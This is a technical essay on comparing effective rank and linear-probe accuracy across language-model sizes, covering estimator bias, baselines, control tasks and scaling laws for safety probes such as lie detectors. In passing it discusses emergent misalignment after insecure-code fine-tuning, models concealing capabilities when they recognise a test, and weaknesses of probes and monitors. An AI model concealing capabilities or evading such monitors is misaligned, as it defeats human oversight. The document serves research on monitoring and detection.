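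A standard bootstrap gives poor error bars for a rank. It draws the same number of prompts with replacement, so each draw contains only about 63% of the original prompts, and having fewer distinct prompts lowers the rank. In one Qwen layer, the full sample gave a rank of 49, but the bootstrap's 95% range was 34 to 38. Drawing a fixed fraction of the prompts without replacement avoids the repeats. The smaller sample still lowers the rank, but it affects every model in the same way if their true ranks are similar.

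### Removing the sample bias

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, remove this bias at its source. For activations $x_i$ with average 0, the sum of squared eigenvalues equals the average of $(x_i \cdot x_j)^2$ over all pairs of samples, including pairs in which $i$ and $j$ are the same sample. In the noise example, the squared product averages $d$ for two different samples but is about $d^2$ for a sample paired with itself. These self-pairs make up $1/n$ of the total, so they add $d^2/n$, which is exactly the excess in step 3. The correction is to leave them out, and to do the same in the numerator:

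$$\hat{D} = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x_i\rVert^2\,\lVert x_j\rVert^2 \text{ over } i \neq j}{\text{average of } (x_i\cdot x_j)^2 \text{ over } i \neq j}$$

In the noise example this gives $d^2/d = d$, whatever the number of samples. The full estimator has extra terms because the average activation must also be estimated from the samples, and these terms use up to four different samples at a time. The ratio of two unbiased estimates is still slightly biased, but Chun and colleagues found this bias negligible compared with the original one.

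They developed the method mainly for brain recordings, where an experimenter sees only some of the neurons, so it can also correct for missing coordinates. A language model's coordinates are all available, so correcting for the number of samples is enough. They confirmed this on a Llama 3 model with 4,096 coordinates, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was far too low at every layer. It still rose towards the middle layers and then fell, as it should, but it missed finer changes that the corrected estimate showed.

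The correction removes bias, but it can't make up for missing data. Suppose the large invented model's uncorrected reading is 470 instead of 471. Solving the formula above for $D$ then gives about 7,830 instead of 8,120, so a 0.2% error becomes an error of nearly 4%. The correction also assumes independent samples. If 500 prompts come from 20 templates, two prompts from the same template are alike, much as a sample is like itself. The researcher can leave out all pairs that share a template, not just the self-pairs.

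### Noise raises the figure and outliers lower it

Some of the variation between activations has nothing to do with the property, such as the effect of how the experimenter happened to word a prompt. Suppose that ten directions carry half of the variance in equal parts, and that noise spreads the other half evenly over all coordinates. With unlimited samples, the results are:

| | Small model | Large model |
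|---|---|---|
| Either measure, without noise | 10 | 10 |
| Participation ratio, with noise | 39 | 40 |
| Entropy rank, with noise | 197 | 570 |

The noise multiplies the participation ratio by about four in both models, because halving each share reduces its square to a quarter. The entropy rank nearly triples from the small model to the large one, even though noise makes up the same share of the variance in both, because it counts the many weak directions in the tail and a wider model has more of them. The participation ratio is therefore a better default for comparing models of different widths, although it is still about four times too high here.

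Outlier coordinates lower the participation ratio, whereas noise raises it. If a single coordinate carries 90% of the variance and ten directions share the rest equally, the ratio falls from 10 to 1.2. An outlier that has the same large value on every prompt has no effect, because centring removes it. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation would reduce the influence of outliers that vary between prompts, but the result would depend on the choice of axes. A simple check is to repeat the calculation without the few most variable coordinates in each model. Noise and outliers can also partly cancel, so a plausible rank does not show that a measurement is free of either.

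A split-half method can remove the noise. Chun and colleagues measure each item twice and multiply values from different repetitions, so that independent noise averages out. Running a language model twice on the same prompt produces the same activations, so the researcher has to write each item in two wordings. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the vectors for item $i$ in the two wordings, after centring each set. A version suited to this case is

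$$\hat{D} = \frac{\text{average of } (x_i\cdot y_i)(x_j\cdot y_j) \text{ over } i \neq j}{\text{average of } (x_i\cdot y_j)(y_i\cdot x_j) \text{ over } i \neq j}$$

Every product pairs one wording with the other, so anything specific to one wording contributes nothing on average. In the example above, the estimate would return to about 10 in both models. The estimate still includes whatever both wordings share, such as the difference between two city names in a pair of statements about capitals.

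### Should the rank be divided by the width?

Many papers divide the effective rank by its maximum, which is the width if there are enough samples. As with ablated heads, a fixed count is then a smaller share of a larger model. For example, 10 directions are 1% of the small invented model's coordinates but 0.12% of the large one's.

The count is more useful for deciding how many directions a monitor has to watch, while the share is relevant to how a model uses its capacity. For a safety property, the count is usually the better main figure to report, with the width next to it so that readers can work out the share. Dividing by width is misleading when the sample is small. With 500 samples of pure noise, the shares come out as 33% and 6% when they should be 100% in both models, so the limit set by sample size looks like a steep decline with width.

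Dividing the participation ratio by its value for random noise with the same $n$ and $d$ makes the result depend on width again. With 500 samples, a property with a true participation ratio of 40 measures 37 in both models. The noise values are 336 and 471, so dividing by them gives 0.11 and 0.08. It is better to report the noise value alongside the measured ratio.

As in steering, a random baseline is easy to beat. Altaf compared two model checkpoints that should have been successive stages of training but turned out to be unrelated. The stable rank of their difference was about 0.077 of the maximum, compared with 0.336 for noise and 0.080 for an actual fine-tuning change. The measure therefore barely distinguished a pair of unrelated models from a model and its fine-tuned version. For honesty, a more demanding baseline would be the rank of differences between two honest answers, or between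 prompts that differ in some unrelated trait.

### What happens to rank as models grow

Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, measured how rank changes with the width of the MLPs. They trained LLaMA-style models with base sizes of 70, 130 and 250 million parameters, and gave the MLPs between one and eight times as many hidden units as the residual stream has coordinates. They then computed both ranks from the covariance of the hidden units' activity and fitted power laws:

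| Base size | Exponent, entropy rank | Exponent, participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 130M | 1.07 | 0.60 |
| 250M | 0.87 | 0.41 |

Doubling the MLP width multiplied the entropy rank by 1.8 to 2.1 but the participation ratio by only 1.3 to 1.5. After division by width, the entropy rank was roughly flat and the participation ratio fell. The paper concludes that wider MLPs mostly add weak directions while the dominant ones saturate early. "Saturate" is a little strong, since the fitted participation ratio keeps rising. The power law also fits poorly for two of the three sizes, explaining only about a quarter of the variation. But the gap between the two measures appears at every size, so effective rank in the same models could seem to grow in proportion to width or much more slowly, depending on the formula.

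Training settings can change the rank as much as size does. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 models with 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters. They measured the entropy rank of the output matrix, which turns the last activation into a score for every possible next token. They calculated this rank from singular values and divided it by the maximum. Larger training batches raised the rank, and weaker weight decay lowered it substantially.

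The best models often had a high rank, but among models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss, rank ranged from about 40% to 80% of the maximum. Earlier work had attributed the decline of small Pythia models late in training to low rank. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter model in nearly the same configuration, and neither its rank nor its performance collapsed. A shorter run with smaller batches did end with a much lower rank, but its performance still did not decline. They recommend comparing ranks only between models with matched training settings, which most released series of different-sized models don't have.

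Even the random seed can affect effective rank. In *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), eight training runs of a GPT-2-sized model differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data. Five converged, with participation ratios of 98 to 107 in the early layers. The other three ended with clearly worse predictions and ratios of 30 to 46. A difference of this size between two released models could therefore come from one bad training run.

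Changes to the weights show no clear trend with model size either. Altaf measured the update that post-training made to each weight matrix in released models. In the SmolLM2 family, the stable rank was 8.6% of the maximum at 135 million parameters, 3.9% at 360 million and 7.5% at 1.7 billion. Stable rank also did not identify alignment training. When Altaf trained a model on human preferences and then repeated this with half of the preference labels swapped at random, the two updates had almost the same stable rank (5.3% and 5.5%), although only the first model learned the preferences. Of all the fine-tuning runs, the one on text with scrambled word order produced the most concentrated update.

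Measuring the effective rank of the full weight matrix instead of the update hides nearly all of what the update changed. Altaf added random noise, as large as the real post-training update, to the 600-million-parameter Qwen3 base model. The effective rank of the model's weights changed by only 0.5%, while its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 60% to about 4%.

### How many directions carry a trait?

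Emergent misalignment would be a good test case for comparing models of different sizes. It occurs when developers fine-tune a model on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, and the model starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers could induce it in every size of a model family and count the directions involved. Existing measurements cover parts of this question, but not how the count changes with model size.

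Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, measured the participation ratio in Qwen3-235B. They asked the model to play 1,000 personas and recorded the activation at the end of each prompt. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the ratio at the final layer was 10.5% lower than in the original model. A control model fine-tuned on secure code showed about a third of this drop, which leaves 7 percentage points attributable to the insecure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference from the control was only half a percentage point. The result comes from one model size and one training run per condition, so it is unclear whether the effect at the last layer is typical.

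*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pools the changes in behaviour caused by 13 fine-tuning datasets and reports an effective dimensionality of only 1.63, with 77.5% of the variance along one direction. If this figure is a participation ratio, that 77.5% share alone keeps it below 1.67. But behaviour can change mainly along one direction even if the internal causes differ.

There is some evidence that different training datasets misalign models along different internal directions. Earlier work found nearly the same direction across datasets, with cosines mostly above 0.8, but *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) tested other kinds of datasets in two 32-billion-parameter models and found that the directions no longer agreed. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made its behaviour worse, while removing that model's own direction helped.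 Within a single fine-tuned model, the changes may be more uniform. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a subspace fitted to the activation changes on training prompts could reconstruct the changes on evaluation prompts reasonably well, whereas random subspaces of the same dimension explained almost nothing. The number of directions a researcher finds for "misalignment" therefore probably depends on how many different training sets they include.

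Dimension counts for other traits come from several models in different families. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) computed directions for about 240 character traits in three models. Explaining 70% of the variance took four dimensions in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, and seven in Llama 3.3 70B. The Llama model is both the largest and the only one from its family, so the effects of size and family can't be separated. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* reports effective ranks of 1.85 to 3.74 for eight persona directions. The maximum for eight directions is 8, regardless of the model's width. For truth, *From Directions to Cones* (2025) found multidimensional representations in models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and leaves open whether larger models have them too.

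A proper test would fine-tune every model in a size series on the same harmful data and on a harmless control, using several seeds, and then apply the split-half estimator to the same prompts in every model. Since the counts so far are mostly below 10, a few hundred prompts might be enough.

### Is a lower rank safer?

Whether concentration is good depends on the property. If a model represents deception along one direction, a single probe may be enough to monitor it. If deception is spread over many directions, a probe trained on some kinds of lies may miss others. Ying and colleagues found that probes for most kinds of falsehood failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear, although a probe trained on all the kinds together worked well. For a safeguard such as refusing harmful requests, concentration is a weakness, because anyone with access to the weights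 has fewer directions to remove. Labunets (2026) found in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* that training a 1-billion-parameter model on refusals with more varied openings can raise the stable rank of refusal-related changes, so this rank can change without a change in model size.

A low rank can also be a symptom of damage, as in Oskin's failed training runs. The models from those runs scored better than healthy ones on a test of how easily a researcher can tell from the weights what drives each unit, so they would have looked like progress in interpretability. A low rank also doesn't mean the mechanism is simple. Nakamura points out that a complicated computation spread over many components can still write its result to a few directions of the residual stream.

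Effective rank also doesn't measure how much of the property there is. If fine-tuning moved every persona the same distance towards malice, the centred participation ratio would not change. Costa and Vicente chose it partly because they wanted to detect a loss of variety rather than a uniform shift. Rescaling the differences doesn't change their effective rank either. The differences between honest and dishonest activations could have an effective rank of 3 in both invented models but be ten times smaller, relative to the activation norm, in the large one. A comparison of ranks should therefore include the size of the average difference relative to that norm.

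## Comparing probe accuracy against matched baselines

Effective rank estimates how many directions a property takes up, but not how well anyone can read the property from them. Probes measure that more directly, but a probe's score also depends on the number of labels, the wording of the examples and the size of the probe, which grows with the width of the model.

### Why width alone helps a probe fit

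A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and predicts "honest" if the total is positive. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many labellings of $n$ examples such a rule can reproduce without error. If the examples are in general position, meaning that they have no accidental alignments, the count for $d$ coordinates and a constant is

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

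out of $2^n$ possible labellings. The fraction of labellings the probe can fit is therefore the chance that $n-1$ tosses of a fair coin give at most $d$ heads.

With 4,000 examples, the 3,999 tosses give about 2,000 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 32. The small invented model has 1,024 coordinates, which is 31 standard deviations below that average, so a probe can fit almost no labelling. The large model has 8,192 coordinates, more than the number of tosses, so a probe can fit every labelling. A probe can fit half of all labellings at $2(d+1)$ examples, which is 2,050 in the small model and 16,386 in the large one.

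A perfect fit to the training examples is not evidence that the large model contains honesty information. Held-out accuracy avoids this problem because, if the labels are random, a probe scores about 50% on new examples at any width, however well it fits the training examples.

Width can still affect held-out scores when the property is real. Suppose that the average honest and dishonest activations are a distance of 2 apart in both models, and that every coordinate also varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. A simple probe uses the difference between the two averages, estimated from $n/2$ examples each:

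1. Each coordinate of the estimated difference has an error with variance $4/n$, so the errors have a total squared length of about $4d/n$.
2. The cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is about $2/\sqrt{4+4d/n} = 1/\sqrt{1+d/n}$.
3. On new examples, the two groups are $2/\sqrt{1+d/n}$ standard deviations apart along the estimated direction.

With 500 examples, this distance is 1.15 in the small model and 0.48 in the large one, which gives AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.63. With unlimited examples, both models reach 0.92. Greater width thus raises the training score but can lower the held-out score when labels are scarce. In real activations, most of the noise lies in far fewer directions than there are coordinates, so width should reduce the held-out score less.

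### What each baseline rules out

A high held-out score can have several explanations besides a clear representation of the property, and each baseline tests one of them.

| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Chance, or always guessing the commonest class | One class is much more common |
| Shuffled labels | Information leaks from training to test, or the layer search inflates the score |
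| Control task | The probe memorises particular words or names |
| Classifier that sees only the words | Vocabulary gives the label away |
| Untrained network of equal width | The architecture passes on enough of the input without any learning |
| The model's own answer when asked | The probe adds nothing to a direct question |
| Activations projected to a common dimension | A wider model gives the probe more weights |

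Always predicting the most common class can give high accuracy. In one task from *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022), a linear probe on GPT-2 identified whether two phrases refer to the same thing with 81.2% accuracy, but always giving the more common answer was right 78.3% of the time. AUROC avoids this problem because guessing scores 0.5 regardless of class balance.

For a shuffled-label baseline, the experimenter permutes the labels and repeats the whole procedure. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, did this ten times for a probe that predicts whether two countries share a border. Accuracy was 0.49 to 0.52 with shuffled labels and 0.81 to 0.87 with the real ones. A shuffled score well above chance would point to a fault in the procedure.

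### Control tasks and selectivity

Shuffling the label of every example separately leaves the probe nothing to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a harder test in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using labels that are random but can be memorised. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising individual words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

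They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model with two layers above its word vectors:

| Probe | Layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The linear probe and the large MLP probe are almost equally accurate, but the MLP probe could have got much of its score by memorising words. Making the MLP probe smaller raised selectivity, and weight decay or fewer training examples could also raise it. Dropout, the most popular remedy at the time, did not reliably do so.

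In the two linear rows, layer 1 is slightly more accurate but layer 2 is more selective, so the control changes which layer looks better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 may be more accurate only because it is closer to the word vectors, which make individual words easier to recognise. A control could reverse a comparison between model sizes in the same way.

For an honesty probe, the experimenter could give each person or city in the statements a random label and test the probe on new statements about the same names. Memorisation helps only with names that appear in both the training and test sets. If the sets share no names, the control score falls to chance and selectivity gives no information beyond the ordinary held-out score.

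Li and colleagues found a problem with subtracting the control score. The method assumes that this score measures what the probe can learn by itself, in which case it should not depend on the network. They ran the control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights:

| Method | Real task, GPT-2 | Control task, GPT-2 | Control task, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 35.8% |
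| MLP probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Trained prompt | 94.3% | 74.5% | 7.7% |

With the same MLP probe, control accuracy was 24 points higher on the trained network than on the one with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. The third method trains vectors that are placed before the text and prompt the model itself to give the label. This method ranks last of the three on selectivity but first against the random-weights baseline, because with random weights it scored only 13.1% on the real task, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common label.

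Selectivity, a probe's accuracy minus its control accuracy, can mislead when researchers compare models of different sizes. Suppose an honesty probe is 95% accurate in both a small and a large model, but control accuracy is 60% in the small model and 75% in the large one because the large model represents names more clearly. Selectivity falls from 35 to 20 percentage points, although honesty is equally readable in both models. Reporting both accuracies is better than reporting only the difference.

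### Words, training and direct questions

On many public safety datasets, vocabulary alone is enough to predict the label. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, tested 14 such datasets with classifiers that use only the words and word pairs in a text, and found AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00. With only 32 labels, a probe on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model reached at least 0.90 on half of these datasets. Scores this high leave little room to detect an effect of model size.

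If every model reads the same text, the text-only baseline is the same for all of them, but if the models write their own replies, each needs its own baseline. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie detectors for four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Gemma's lies were much easier to recognise from the text alone, with an AUROC of 0.91 compared with 0.78 for Mistral. Access to the models' internals added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral, so both detectors ended near 0.99. These scores are the best of 64 runs on the test set, so they are somewhat too high.

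**Untrained network.** A network with random weights preserves a lot of information about its input words. Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's upper layers with an untrained network, and a probe on it predicted parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% for the trained second layer. The probe on the trained layer relied much less on recognising individual words (selectivity 31.4, against 20.6), so that layer had learned something. The untrained network should have the same width as the trained one, since a wider random layer probably preserves more of the input.

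A partly trained model is a more demanding baseline. In the OLMo-3 family, Wu and Wei found a probe error (1 minus AUROC) of 0.177 for the 32-billion-parameter model after 15,000 training steps and 0.111 for the finished 7-billion-parameter model. Probes can therefore have lower error on a fully trained small model than on a much larger one early in training.

A probe can also be compared with the model's own answer. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) asks the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and takes the log-probability of "No" minus that of "Yes". This gives a continuous score even if the model always answers "Yes", so researchers can compute its AUROC and compare it directly with the probe's. The result depends on the prompt. On all five language tasks in *Probing via Prompting*, the trained prompt extracted more from GPT-2 than either probe did, while prompts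 written by hand worked poorly.

**Common dimension.** Goyal and colleagues project each activation to 256 dimensions, so the probe's size doesn't depend on the model's width. This rules out an advantage from extra weights, but it can put the wider model at a disadvantage. In the example with independent noise in every coordinate, a random projection from $d$ to 256 dimensions keeps, on average, $256/d$ of the squared distance between the two groups, while the noise in each remaining direction stays the same. The distance falls from 2 standard deviations to 1.0 in the small model and 0.35 in the large one, so even with unlimited labels the AUROCs are 0.76 and 0.60. Very little is lost if the noise and the difference between the groups lie in far fewer than 256 directions. The projection is therefore more useful as a check on the full-width result than as a replacement for it.

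### How probe error falls with model size

Wu and Wei ran the largest study so far of how probe accuracy changes with model size and the number of labels. They built six datasets from minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the part that decides the label. One pair is "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence ending in "United States Marine Corps".

The study covers 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on between 32 and a million labels and tested on 36,000 separate examples. The main probe reads every layer at every token, and a separate linear probe reads the last token at one layer.

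On the true/false statements, with a million labels, probe error in the seven Qwen 2.5 models fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. The power law

$$E(N) = 0.147\,N^{-0.216}$$

with $N$ in billions of parameters, fits all seven to within 0.012. Each doubling of model size multiplies the error by $2^{-0.216} = 0.86$. The other tasks follow the same form with different slopes:

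| Task | What differs within a pair | Factor per doubling | Labels for an error of 0.10 at 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Whether the stated fact is true | 0.86 | 2,900 |
| Sycophancy | Whether the user's claim, which the assistant accepts, is true | 0.75 | 780 |
| Policy violation | Whether the content breaks the rule shown with it | 0.89 | 88,000 |
| General harm | Whether a request is harmful | 0.75 | 120 |
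| Jailbreak | The same, inside a text meant to make the model comply | 0.87 | 20,000 |
| Prompt injection | The same, inside data that an agent reads | 0.88 | 1,300 |

Error fell with model size in all 30 combinations of task and family, for both kinds of probe. This is strong evidence for the direction of the trend, but the slope is less certain. On the truth task, each doubling of model size multiplied error by 0.76 for Qwen 3.5, 0.79 for Gemma 4, 0.89 for OLMo-3 and 0.93 for Ministral 3, but OLMo-3 has only two sizes and Ministral 3 has three. Fitting only two neighbouring Qwen 2.5 models would give a factor between 0.67 and 1.06, depending on the pair, and the estimate became stable only with about four sizes spanning a factor of ten.

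The slope also depends on the probe. The Qwen 2.5 factor is 0.82 with the last-token probe and 0.86 with the all-layer probe, because the all-layer probe raises AUROC by 0.08 on the smallest model but by less than 0.005 on the two largest.

The all-layer probe has more layers to read in a deeper model, which could have caused the trend by itself. Wu and Wei checked this with three pairs of models that differ in size but have the same number of layers. On all six tasks, the probe's error was lower for the larger model of each pair, and the average drop matched the power law's prediction.

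The experiments included no control tasks, and the truth dataset has a spelling cue. For the given name of Genichi Kawakami, the true answer is "Gen'ichi" and the false one is "Angelo", so a classifier can often succeed by comparing spellings. A classifier given only the text reached an AUROC of 0.85 on given names and 0.61 on another type of fact. Part of the trend on this task could therefore come from larger models representing spelling better.

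### The number of labels changes the gap

To describe how error falls as labels are added, Wu and Wei extend the law to

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

where $D$ is the number of labels and $B$ is about 3,400 for truth in Qwen 2.5. The error starts at 0.5 and falls towards the floor $E(N)$. The last fraction is the part of that distance still to cover.

Here is the calculation for 1,000 labels in the smallest and largest models, which have 0.49 and 72.7 billion parameters:

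1. The floors $E(N)$ are 0.172 and 0.058.
2. The values of $D\sqrt{N}$ are 700 and 8,530, so the fractions still to cover are 0.83 and 0.287.
3. The errors are $0.172 + 0.328 \times 0.83 = 0.444$ and $0.058 + 0.442 \times 0.287 = 0.185$.

The predicted AUROCs are therefore about 0.56 and 0.82. The same steps for other budgets give:

| Labels | AUROC, 0.5B | AUROC, 72B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
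| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Unlimited | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.11 |

Every row compares the same models, but the gap at 1,000 labels is more than twice the gap at saturation. With 100 labels, size seems to matter little because both probes are still close to chance. The test-awareness studies computed their directions from only 203 pairs of prompts, so their trends may partly reflect how quickly a probe learns from each model.

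The law is approximate, with an error of 0.03 on average and 0.115 at worst across the 70 measurements, and it understates the difference in learning speed. It implies that covering half the distance to the floor takes about 4,900 labels in the smallest model and 400 in the largest, while separate fits give 8,200 and 240. With those values, the AUROCs at 1,000 labels would be about 0.54 and 0.86. In the measured curves, reaching an AUROC of 0.80 took 310,000 labels in the smallest model and 480 in the largest.

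Probes on wider models need fewer labels here, whereas in the example with independent noise they need more. This is despite the all-layer probe having 30 times as many weights at 72 billion parameters as at 0.5 billion. It could be because wider models separate true and false statements better, or because their noise lies in relatively few directions.

The number of labels can also change which probe is better. With 32 labels on the 72-billion-parameter model, the last-token probe led the all-layer probe by 0.28 AUROC. With 10,000 or more labels, the all-layer probe led slightly. For the 32-billion-parameter model, laws fitted to the smaller models predicted that the two probes' AUROC curves would cross at 9,300 labels, and they crossed at 9,100.

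Laws fitted to the smaller models of a family predicted the next model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a straight line through the last two models. Laws fitted to base models do not apply to chat-tuned ones. Those fitted to the base Qwen 2.5 models overestimated the error of the chat-tuned versions in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average.

### Which model improved more?

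Even with matched labels and probes, the choice of scale can change which model appears to have improved more. Suppose a new training method raises the AUROC of an honesty probe from 0.70 to 0.80 in the small invented model and from 0.92 to 0.96 in the large one. A classifier that sees only the words of the replies scores 0.60 for the small model and 0.90 for the large one, both before and after the new training.

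| Measure | Small model | Large model | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.92 to 0.96 | Small |
| Probe error | 0.30 to 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.04 | Small |
| Log error | Error falls by a third | Error falls by half | Large |
| Distance between groups, in standard deviations | 0.74 to 1.19 | 1.99 to 2.48 | Nearly equal |
| Share of chance error removed | 40% to 60% | 84% to 92% | Small |
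| Share of words-only error removed | 25% to 50% | 20% to 60% | Large |

AUROC and probe error always agree, because probe error is 1 minus AUROC. Log error treats equal ratios of error as equal gains, which suits a power law because each doubling of model size then counts as the same gain. The distance between groups again assumes that the groups are normally distributed with equal variance.

The last two rows use $1 - E/E_0$, where $E_0$ is the baseline's error. Liétard and colleagues call this the probe error reduction and use it to compare errors in different units, such as kilometres and population. With shuffled labels as the baseline, the reduction for an MLP probe predicting city locations rose from 0.48 in BERT-base to 0.59 in BERT-large. Switching from a chance baseline to a words-only baseline reverses the ranking in the table, so a reduction means little unless the researcher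 names the baseline. The reduction also becomes unstable when $E_0$ is close to zero.

Log error is very sensitive to wrong labels. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels in a balanced test set are wrong at random, the measured error is

$$E_{\text{measured}} = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)E$$

With 2% wrong labels, the large model's error seems to fall from 0.097 to 0.058, a drop of 40% instead of 50%. The small model's drop barely changes, from 33% to 31%. Wrong labels therefore flatten the trend most where probes are most accurate. This may be one reason for the shallow slope on policy violations, where Wu and Wei suspect the labels are noisier than in their other datasets.

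Probe error on a logarithmic axis is probably the best main measure for a trend over model sizes, with the baseline errors plotted on the same axis. Readers can then calculate the other measures from these errors.

### A matched comparison

1. **Examples.** Use the same texts for every model where possible, build them from minimal pairs, and split them by fact, template or source.
2. **Labels.** Train on the same examples at the same series of label counts, from a few dozen until the curves level off, with several random draws at each count. The scores at equal label counts show how well a monitor would work on a given budget. The levels at which the curves flatten show how much the probe can read from each model. If a curve is still rising, the score is only a lower limit on what the probe could read.
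3. **Probe size.** Use the same kind of probe throughout, preferably a linear one. In 13 models, replacing the linear probe with an MLP probe changed the average AUROC at a million labels by less than 0.005. Repeat the comparison with activations projected to a few common dimensions, such as 256 and 1,024.
4. **Regularization.** Do not fix one penalty on the weights for all models. If activations are twice as long, the probe needs weights only half as large, and a penalty on squared weights falls to a quarter. Standardise the activations with the training data, then choose each model's penalty from the same wide range on validation data.
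5. **Layer search.** Search the same few relative depths in every model, on validation data. For truth, the best layer lay between 64% and 80% of the way through all seven Qwen 2.5 models, so 70% would be a reasonable depth to fix in advance. Other properties may need a different depth.
6. **Baselines.** Run each baseline with the same number of labels as the probe, and include the layer search when shuffling labels. In the lie-detection study of Goyal and colleagues, one hidden layer improved on the outputs alone by about 0.19 AUROC with 100 transcripts but by only 0.08 with 3,000, because the detectors without hidden layers gained more from extra data.
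7. **Uncertainty.** Resample whole pairs of test examples, not single texts, and repeat the training with new seeds. For the slope over model sizes, also show how much it changes without each model in turn.

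## What a better probe score in a larger model means

Probes usually read safety-relevant properties more accurately from larger models, as Wu and Wei found for truth, sycophancy and harm. A rising score has several possible explanations, and most of them give little indication of how a model will behave, so the trend is not necessarily good news about the models.

### Four explanations for a rising score

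A lie detector might have an AUROC of 0.85 in our small invented model and 0.95 in the large one. Researchers usually assume that the large model represents honesty more clearly, with activations for lies and honest answers further apart.

The large model may also just understand the test better. A model can lie only about facts it knows, and it has to follow the instruction to lie. If it gives the true answer to a fraction $u$ of the prompts that tell it to lie, those answers carry the wrong label. Even a perfect lie detector can't tell them from other honest answers, so it ranks them correctly only half the time:

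$$\text{AUROC} = (1-u)\cdot 1 + u\cdot 0.5 = 1 - \frac{u}{2}$$

If $u$ is 30% in the small model and 10% in the large one, the scores are 0.85 and 0.95, even if both models represent honesty equally clearly.

A probe may also score better in a larger model because it has learned something that merely accompanies lying in its training data, which the larger model represents more clearly. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) describes deception classifiers that mostly separated recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. The training data alone cannot rule out some correlates. When a model answers truthfully, the correct answer is also the answer it is about to give, so a probe trained only on such cases could be detecting either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites earlier work that tested such probes on untruthful answers. Probes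 at middle layers usually matched the correct answer, while those at later layers sometimes matched the output. If the best layer differs between two model sizes, the probe may therefore be measuring something different in each.

The score doesn't support the last explanation, that the large model is safer. AUROC measures how often the probe scores a random lie above a random honest answer, which doesn't depend on how often the model lies. Suppose the small model lies in 2% of its answers and a monitor catches 60% of those lies, while the large model lies in 10% and the monitor catches 90%. Undetected lies then make up 0.8% of the small model's answers and 1.0% of the large model's, even though the monitor works better on the large model.

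For some properties, a higher score is a bad sign. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* warns that models able to recognise a test may conceal dangerous capabilities during it. A probe that detects test awareness more easily is useful to an auditor, but the awareness itself makes the audit less trustworthy.

### Four lie detectors on 31 models

Cooney and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of lie detectors across models, covering 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. They tested four detectors:

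| Detector | What it reads | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought judge | The model's written reasoning and answer | No training; another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, grades each response |
| Apollo probe | Activations averaged over the answer | Factual statements under honest or deceptive instructions |
| Did-You-Lie probe | The activation at "yes" or "no" after the question "did you lie?" | Answers about which country a city is in |
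| Unrelated-questions classifier | Log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 follow-up questions | True and false answers to science questions |

The Apollo probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*.

The test used trivia questions with 64 system prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. Cooney and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so a model that gave a false answer probably knew the truth. As a result, each model has its own set of questions. They also note that role-play may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case its answer isn't a lie.

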